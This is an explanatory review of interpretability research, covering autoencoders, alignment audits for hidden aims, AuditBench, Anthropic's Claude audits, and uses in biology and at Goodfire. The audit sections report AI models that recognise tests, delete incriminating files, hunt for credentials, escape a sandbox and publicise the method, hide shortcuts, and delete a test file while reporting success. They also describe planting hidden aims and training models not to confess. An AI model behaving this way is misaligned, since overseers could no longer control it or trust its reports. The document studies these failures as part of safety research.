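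Gao granted that the comparison was less direct because it was between different models, as the group had built its own to be readable. Randomly chosen parts of the new models were also much harder to interpret than the parts in the selected circuits. A comment on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raised the more basic problem that a small circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses. Suppose one component raises the score for an answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for the smallest circuit will discard them, even though the model uses both.

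These circuits may be accurate, but the models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Gao accepted that the method could not scale to the largest models, but hoped that researchers could learn from a fully understood small model how to understand a bigger one. Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that the compute needed to train readable models would fall enough for that.

One reply to Gao's essay gave another argument for the ambitious aim. If developers use a simple probe to find bad behaviour and then train it away, the model may keep the behaviour in a form the probe can't detect. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could help developers fix the cause. A different reply objected that no one could hold all of a large model's detail in mind, and that if "full understanding" means only good approximate answers, the ambitious aim is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

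Gao and Google DeepMind, both leading designers of autoencoders, disagreed much more about how ambitious interpretability research should be than about autoencoders. Gao's new evidence came from a different method, so both had shifted their attention away from autoencoders.

### Curiosity and practical goals

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the change in a comment on the December statement. Ngo argued that major scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton, for example, could not have planned his theory of mechanics around its later effects on the world. In Ngo's view, researchers who pursue only work with a clear path to impact within ten years may never make such discoveries.

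Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March report, replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. Shah thought that measures such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one would know in advance that the problem was solved. Ngo answered that such work might help but could also do harm, and that relying on it without a principled understanding meant "getting lucky". Another participant pointed out that curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, including the progress that now worried them.

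The evidence does not settle this. The Gemini and Claude cases support Shah's claim that researchers can solve useful problems with partial understanding, but they concern current models and provide little evidence about whether the same methods would prevent a catastrophe. Ngo's historical examples show that unplanned science can be enormously valuable, but they were chosen because they succeeded.

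Google DeepMind's team accepted that the largest breakthroughs might come from undirected work, and its members disagreed about how much of it the field needed. But since most people in interpretability already preferred curiosity-driven research, they thought the next researcher to join would do more good on practical problems. At the NeurIPS workshop that month, Bau (2025) responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* by comparing the changes in interpretability with those in Venetian glassmaking on the island of Murano in the 17th century.

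### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for openly changing course but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, and he blamed its later popularity partly on excessive admiration for Chris Olah.

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had set out the reasoning in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers in May 2025. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be much simpler.

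The persistent reconstruction errors fit this argument, and Hendrycks had expressed his scepticism publicly long before the negative results. But the argument applies to explanations of a whole model. Many safety questions are narrower, such as whether a request is harmful, which could be determined almost perfectly from one linear direction. The argument also doesn't explain why latents should do worse than a linear probe, since both simplify the same activations.

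Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, was more hopeful about the general problem in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. His argument is a reason to keep looking for better methods, but it doesn't support any particular one.

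### How researchers now divide their effort

Not all the large laboratories followed Google DeepMind. Gao's group at OpenAI continued to pursue complete understanding, but through new models instead of autoencoders. Anthropic took both approaches, using simple steering in its audit and developing methods for tracing circuits in its commercial models. Gao described the circuit-tracing work as giving up some rigour to reach that scale. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in April 2025 for more interpretability research and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

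Some researchers also continued to support autoencoders, mostly for discovery. In *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues proposed using them to discover unknown concepts in model auditing and in the social and health sciences. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after its December statement.

Few estimates exist of how many people work on pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Its list of people associated with the approach includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does such research full time, so the category is loosely defined.

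By 2026, the division into two camps had become too simple. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe six research programmes, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. In the other four, researchers study how abilities form during training, try to predict and prevent bad behaviour before training ends, teach models to explain themselves, or automate the analysis with other models. The programmes overlap; for example, a researcher might use a simple probe during training as an early warning.

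Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic work as quick to have an effect and easy to apply to large models, but only moderately robust against deceptive ones. They rate ambitious work as slow and hard to scale but highly robust. That robustness rating assumes researchers achieve full understanding, and most results so far come from small, controlled settings. They recommend choosing a programme according to the problem and the resources available, but do not say how many people the field should assign to each.

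## Interpretability in audits of language models for hidden aims

The original safety argument for interpretability was that a model's internals might reveal an aim that its behaviour conceals. Investigators put that argument into practice in alignment audits, which examine a model, usually before release, for aims and habits that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of such audits, and some researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 later developed auditing methods.

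### The auditing game

When investigators find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it is safe or they missed something. In an *auditing game*, the right answer is known because one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit. Investigators who don't know what it is then try to find it. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers judge a tool in these games by its "uplift", or how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it.

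In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which described an influential auditing game. The paper introduced *user persona sampling*, a way of questioning a model that uses the special markers showing who is speaking in a chatbot's training conversations. The auditor ends the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say next. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. The auditors also tried leaving out the markers and having the model continue plain text. Neither technique requires access to the model's activations.

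Semantic search turned out to be a good baseline for the game, although sparse autoencoders, a more complex method, had at first looked like the best tool. Semantic search finds the passages in the training data that are closest in meaning to a query. A search for "flattery", for example, can find a passage about telling people what they want to hear, even if the word never appears in it.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results that month, Marks cited this baseline as a reason to think that interpretability in general is less needed than people had thought, because people can understand training data without it more easily than expected. A strong baseline can also mean that the task was less impressive than it seemed, which would count against autoencoders in particular, but Marks gave that explanation little weight here.

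Semantic search can reveal a hidden aim only if auditors have the training data, which companies seldom give to outsiders, and the data contains text about that aim. If a model picked up the aim from rewards in training, there might be no such text. Another participant in the discussion thought that methods which don't look inside the model can answer many questions about its behaviour today but may not always be enough. That is a reason to continue interpretability research, though it depends on a prediction about future models.

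### A larger test with 56 models

One game with one model gives little evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to play an invented assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had behaved that way, an idea the team took from Anthropic's earlier game. Many models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. Some learned only to imitate answers that gave nothing away, while the rest also learned to avoid the answers in which they had confessed. This added training made them harder to audit.

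An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, which differed between conditions. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plain text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
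| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools work entirely through text. Without the helper model, they were no better than chat alone, so the gain came from trying many varied prompts at once.

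The agent's internal tools did less well. The two best were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a form of steering based on confessions. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

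How the agent received the autoencoder's output may explain part of this. The tool showed which latents were most active on 50 general prompts, and a secret loyalty that appears only when a certain country comes up might not show up on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it called the tools too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a guess. An experienced person might have done better with the same latents.

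A more general limitation is that these audits rely on planted behaviours. Results can vary considerably with how researchers plant a behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* leaves open whether a tool's advantage also holds for behaviours that arise naturally.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and believed it was the first company to do so with a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a public report on its abilities and safety tests, describes the examination.

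One test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test might behave differently in real use.

The model might have recognised some tests without mentioning them, so discarding the cases in which it mentioned a test would not have been enough, and Anthropic looked at its activations. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared the latents' activity early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with their activity in the finished model. On the tests for misbehaviour, latents for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those whose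 activity had increased most, whereas on ordinary documents the latents' activity had hardly changed.

The team then tried to suppress the recognition by subtracting 14 directions that might represent it, one at a time, from the model's activations at every token. Four of the directions came from pairs of prompts. One of these was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". The other ten directions were autoencoder latents.

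All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Most either had no effect on misbehavior or made the model misbehave in 1% to 5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. In one scenario, emails revealed that an assistant had shared company secrets and that an inspection was coming. Normally the model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After the researchers subtracted the direction for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

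This was simple steering because it required no account of how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its choices. A direction can be found by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand the mechanism. The team used sparse autoencoders to find ten of the directions and to show that the recognition had grown during training. But it already had a strong clue to that growth, because the model had mentioned tests more and more often as training went on.

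Another method used in the audit, which came from the interpretability company Goodfire, didn't look at activations at all. It compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 2 and the old one gives it 1, the amplified score with α at 1 is 3. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way made the model point out tests more often and sooner.

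The audit is good evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. As a check, the team subtracted ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones, and none caused misbehaviour. The check is weaker for the four directions from prompts, because the team had not matched their strengths to those of the latents.

The model's recognition of tests seems to account for part of its improvement over Sonnet 4, and how large a part depends on the test. The common claim that measured misalignment fell to zero because the model recognised tests therefore goes too far. In a second set of 50 scenarios, about sabotaging research, the same treatment raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. In a third set, about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

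The figure of 8% or 9% is the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths the team had adjusted to make the effects visible, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use either. With only 100 scenarios, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 4% to 15%, so the small gap between this result and Sonnet 4's 11% could be due to chance. Steering could also have damaged the model's reasoning, an explanation Anthropic considered for the deleted files.

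Some of the directions may also have represented more than the recognition of tests. If a direction also represented ethical caution, subtracting that direction would make the model less careful even if it had never suspected a test. Anthropic thought this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the latents' labels referred to good or bad behaviour. But the latent for fake or suspicious content also promoted the word "fraud", and a model less alert to fraud might be more likely to take part in it.

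A later experiment makes this worry more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. Weakening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching. Strengthening the latent also stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. The latent evidently represented both the concept of risky code and disapproval of it.

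Despite these uncertainties, Anthropic could act on the audit's finding that its tests were too easy to recognise. This supports the view Marks had expressed in the March discussion that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

### Internal methods in release decisions

After the audit, Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. The company based its decision to release Sonnet 4.5 on tests of whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and chose its safeguards according to the results. The card's summary of that decision does not mention examining the model's internals.

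In February 2026, before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while researchers in alignment, interpretability and security tested it. In one of about a dozen lines of work, they ran an automated audit while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested, as researchers had done with Sonnet 4.5. The group found no sign of consistent hidden aims and recommended wider internal use, which the company then allowed.

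The review missed the worst behaviour. In later internal use, early versions of the model took reckless shortcuts and in rare cases tried to cover them up. During one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a closed computer system and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic said that the review had tested too few long working sessions, which are hard for automated auditors to imitate, and that one day was too short to catch rare behaviour. Internal methods were of limited help because researchers could apply them only to situations they had thought to create.

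Interpretability methods were more useful after the model had misbehaved. When it hid what it had done, latents for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the early versions of the model had represented their actions as deceptive.

Internal methods also led to changes during training. The team chose latents for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, and regularly checked them on samples of the model's training sessions. It flagged a session if a latent was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Another model then sorted the flagged sessions and removed innocent cases, such as fiction about deceit, and people read the most worrying ones. In one flagged session, the model was told to delete some files but had no tool to delete them because of a mistake in the set-up. It emptied the files instead,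 while a latent for guilt and shame was active. Rewarding this could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. The company sometimes fixed problems the monitoring uncovered, but it never trained the model directly on the latents' values, which might have taught it to hide the signs.

The autoencoders still missed things. In one training session the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. An *activation verbaliser*, a version of the model trained to put activations into words, produced descriptions such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". No autoencoder latent showed that the model was thinking about its grade, perhaps because the dictionary was too small. The verbaliser can invent details, so the team gave weight to its descriptions only when the same idea came up repeatedly.

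Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. In June, it released Claude Mythos 5, although it reported that this model still sometimes took reckless actions and that the model's internals indicated it was aware of breaking rules when it did.

In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes this to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, which had made the company less certain. It includes the analysis of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the assessment is. This analysis helps the company judge how far to trust its behavioural tests. Those tests, along with incidents in use, account for the published decisions.

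That role has become more important as models recognise more tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discussed the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the conversations from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge linked internal signs of recognising a test to something the model chose to do. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. As cheema argued, readers can't tell how much to discount the test results without such an estimate. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had at least attempted one.

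### The people who did this work

Several of the people behind these methods had done early work on sparse autoencoders. Aidan Ewart, the mathematics student who co-wrote the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders in language models, was the second-listed author of *AuditBench* in February 2026. Sparse autoencoders were of little use in *AuditBench*'s tests.

Marks published the auditing game about a year after *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and also co-authored *AuditBench*. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar in Neel Nanda's stream, published work in 2023 on finding circuits. He was on Google DeepMind's team when it reported its negative results in March 2025, and had moved to Anthropic by the time *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026.

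Karvonen, a researcher outside Anthropic, led the 2024 work on testing autoencoders with board games and was first author of the December 2025 paper on activation oracles. Anthropic uses a closely related tool, the activation verbaliser, in its own audits. The company first called this tool an "activation oracle" too, but renamed it because it is trained differently.

These people took roughly one to three years to move from early interpretability papers to audit work, longer than a first conference paper takes. Their names appear on well-known papers, so the range doesn't show how long a typical entrant would need or how many never do audit work.

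Six of the 11 *AuditBench* authors were in training programmes. Five were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which Anthropic supports outside researchers on safety projects, and the sixth was at MATS and the University of Freiburg. The other five authors worked at Anthropic. One of the fellows, Kai Fronsdal, was also first author of the paper on Petri, which tests behaviour through conversation alone. Anthropic later used a version of Petri to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models.

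Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic carried out the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The influence of researchers who entered the field after 2022 is easier to trace through the audit's methods than through its staff. Its autoencoder technique drew heavily on the 2023 papers, and its method of exaggerating differences came from Goodfire, a company founded in 2024.

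## Use in biology, vision and business, and the share of work on safety

Researchers soon used sparse autoencoders to study models of proteins and DNA, not only to look for hidden aims in chatbots. Investors put more than $200 million into Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Some of this work has little to do with safety, which matters when judging what the influx achieved.

### A protein model with an answer key

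A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. It learns from the sequences of natural proteins, and researchers use it to predict a protein's structure and function, though they know little about how it does so. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024), both at Stanford, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, a protein model with eight million parameters. Each layer had 320 neurons, and each autoencoder had just over 10,000 latents. They published the work a little over a year after the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models.

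Nobody has a list of the features a chatbot ought to contain, but biologists have something close to one for proteins. The database Swiss-Prot records which parts of a protein are binding sites, which hold a chemical bond, which belong to a *domain* (a section that recurs in many proteins), and so on. Simon and Zou compared their latents with 433 of these concepts, using a standard score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

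Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall on amino acids with the concept. Recall is normally the share of amino acids with the concept that activate the latent, but this penalises latents that are more specific than the database. One latent activated on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It activated on those positions in all 45 test proteins and never outside the domain, so its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall by domain, counting a domain as detected if the latent activated anywhere inside it, which raised this latent's F1 to 1.

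A latent or neuron counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on both an initial set of proteins and a held-out set. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Each layer had over 30 times as many latents as neurons, so the difference in proportion is smaller. At best, about a quarter of the latents matched a concept, against 14% of the neurons. The difference in range is more impressive, since the latents covered up to 143 different concepts and the neurons only 15.

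A larger dictionary also has more chances to match a concept by luck. To test this, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained autoencoders on the result. None of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds each tracked a single type of amino acid, much like the latents for "Tuesday" in untrained language models. The protein annotations completely separated the trained model from the shuffled one, which explanation scores had not done for large language models. But ESM-2-8M is tiny, so a larger protein model would make the comparison fairer.

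The annotations also have limits. Three latents matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors. One was specific to that family and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two responded to many kinds of barrels and scored 0.793 and 0.611, although they may be good detectors of barrels in general. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of latents. The rest could represent unrecorded biology or nothing useful. Simon and Zou had a language model describe latents, using 40 example proteins for each, and tested such descriptions on 1,200 latents by how well they predicted the latents' activity.

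A match also doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives the same warning about attention heads that track a protein's shape. Simon and Zou partly addressed this problem by changing the values of particular latents, which altered the model's predictions for amino acids elsewhere in the chain.

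The practical benefit for biologists is new hypotheses to check. If a latent that normally tracks a binding site responds to a protein with no such label, the database may be missing an entry. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a later use of autoencoders on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The latents picked out known causes of heat resistance and some new candidates, but interpreting the latents still depended heavily on experts reading them by hand.

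### Vision

The field's first circuits came from an image classifier, but most of its researchers later moved to language models. In a funding request on Manifund, the organisers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision attributed this shift to the close connection between language models and safety. They expected the imbalance to fade as companies built vision into their large models.

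Most of the organisers were academics in computer vision. They invited work on comparing different networks, finding design flaws, reducing bias and editing what a model can produce. One organiser, Joanna Materzyńska, had worked on removing concepts from image generators, which could help artists who don't want a model to reproduce their work. When the organisers mentioned safety, they mostly meant bias, harmful content and hallucination (confident false output), and they did not discuss models that deceive their developers.

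### Goodfire

Goodfire's three leaders combined business and research experience, according to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). Eric Ho, the chief executive, had founded the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, had been its founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic took part in the second round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million, 23 times the public grant for NDIF, the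 academic service that runs large models for researchers.

Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers inspect and change a model's internal features. Its later product, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives designing models and extracting scientific knowledge from them as the two main uses of its platform. As an example of model design, it reports halving a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during training. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that, in materials science, feedback from a model's internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials.

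Goodfire has studied Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts". Goodfire also examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on data about epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks that affect how cells use DNA. It reports finding a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and considers this the first major discovery in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a large pretrained model.

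Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. In 2024 it said it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". An earlier statement gave its goal as a "safe transition into a post-AGI world", in which AI has reached human-level general ability. By May 2026 Goodfire described its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", which still includes safety but puts more emphasis on building better models. *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire's page advertising Silico, lists uses that include debugging failures and learning from less data, but does not mention deception. Goodfire also tells customers there that the internals that make a model interpretable "make it more capable". In 2023 Neel Nanda had worried that interpretability would help companies build more powerful models, which Goodfire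 now presents as a benefit.

Some of Goodfire's work concerns safety. Besides the method used in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company has published research on monitoring whether models recognise when they are being tested. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used its open models and training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

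Goodfire also gained access to a commercial laboratory. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined to be bought because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine the company's models from within.

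Unlike typical inspectors, Goodfire's researchers are to help monitor training, debug models and improve alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own staff, but will also publish some. By contrast, Apollo Research, another of the four groups, will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer even if it gives the public little independent evidence about them.

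### A dispute over the cat and car neuron

Goodfire also pays for basic research, some of which challenges the reasoning behind sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In* at OpenAI, revisits the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for such neurons in that model, and that this one responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes the unreadable neurons in the last layer to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. He reports that 99–100% of neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data.

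Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to separate features. Much of the work on better autoencoders would then have addressed a smaller problem than it seemed.

Others were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays reactions gathered by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment theory, estimated that less than 0.01% of a top model's workings are understood. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be roughly right, because labelling each neuron does not explain how billions of connections produce a decision.

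testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work on neurons but recalled why the field began, which was to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate problems in future models. A neuron that is easy to explain on ordinary text could still do something else on the rare inputs where a model misbehaves. For safety, the explanations therefore need testing on those inputs as well.

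### How much of the work addresses safety

Any estimate of the share of interpretability research that serves safety depends on what counts. Three grades are useful:

- **Named safety problem:** the research tries to detect, explain or prevent a particular danger, such as a model that hides its aims. *AuditBench* is an example.
- **Basic science:** the research tries to understand networks or improve the tools for studying them, and might later help with a safety problem. The toy models of superposition and most autoencoder designs belong here.
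- **Other purpose:** success means something else, such as a better map of proteins or a cheaper product.

It makes sense to classify a paper by what it tests, since a sentence about safety is easy to add to an introduction. Some papers are still hard to classify. For example, reducing hallucinations makes a model safer for a patient who asks it about medicines, but does little to prevent it from deceiving its developers. The share of work on safety would be much larger if it included bias, hallucination and resistance to attack than if it included only deception and loss of control.

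The call for papers for the first mechanistic interpretability workshop, held at ICML in July 2024, gives some idea of what the organisers wanted. They listed six topics, which were techniques, exploring models, superposition, automation, basic science and applications. Their examples of applications were jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and hallucinations. They also suggested reducing flattery as a real-world test, but did not mention hidden aims.

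A year later, ICML (2025) hosted a workshop on "actionable" interpretability, whose call for papers listed practical uses first. The organisers named hallucination, bias and adversarial robustness, along with healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. They also asked for comparisons with simpler techniques such as prompting, and for papers questioning whether interpretability needs to be practical. The call put more weight on usefulness, but mostly on usefulness to people who build or buy AI products.

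Judging by their titles, the five papers that won prizes in 2024 were also all basic science. They covered the geometry of concepts, reading information from activations, tests of circuits, problems with causal explanations, and autoencoders trained on board-game models. But five papers are too few to show much about all 93 accepted papers. Even if 45% of those had addressed a named safety problem, five chosen at random would include no such paper about one time in 20. The reviewers also looked for originality and technical strength, which may favour basic science.

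The calls for papers and the prizes suggest that most of the 2024 workshop was basic science, with a smaller group of papers on specific safety problems, but they aren't enough to estimate a percentage. To estimate one, two people could separately classify the abstracts of all 93 papers, using rules written beforehand, and report how often they disagreed.

Job counts are not a good measure of how much interpretability work is on safety, because nearly a quarter of the interpretability jobs in the 2025 headcount were at Goodfire, which also sells model design and searches for biomarkers.

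### Drift or support

One view is that work outside safety is a drift away from it. If newcomers trained with money from safety charities go on to improve commercial models, that money may make systems more capable instead of safer. Customers also influence which problems a company works on, and they will usually pay more readily to fix a visible failure than to look for a hidden one.

Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that the company's move toward using interpretability in training set off a debate among safety researchers about whether interpretability could remain an independent check. Suppose developers have a probe that detects false statements, and they reward a model whenever the probe gives a low reading. The model might become more honest, or it might keep making false statements but represent them in a way the probe misses. Both outcomes give a low reading, so the developers can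 no longer use the probe to distinguish them. Anthropic avoided training Claude Mythos Preview directly on its latents for this reason. Goodfire's approach could still be compatible with safety testing if developers kept some detectors out of training and used them only to check the result.

The opposite view is that outside work brings in resources that safety research would not otherwise have. Goodfire's investors were backing a business and would probably not have given most of their $207 million to AI safety charities. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* lists testing for flattery and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, among the expected uses of better tools. A company with paying customers can build software for very large models that a university group could not afford to build, and safety researchers may be able to use the same methods.

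Critics who say the field has drifted from safety also assume that researchers on other topics would otherwise have worked on it. That seems unlikely for most computer vision professors or for researchers who study proteins. It is more plausible for someone like McGrath, who had led an interpretability team at a major AI laboratory, or for graduates of programmes such as MATS. How much safety research loses to other work therefore depends mainly on what a fairly small number of experienced people do.

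Biology's most distinctive contribution is a body of established facts against which researchers can check their interpretations of a model. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot to show that their latents matched facts established independently of the model, and similar tests could help researchers choose between autoencoder designs. However, the results may not carry over to the concepts that matter most for safety. Laboratory experiments can confirm the location of a binding site, but researchers have no comparable record of when a language model is being deceptive, except in models where they introduced the deception themselves.
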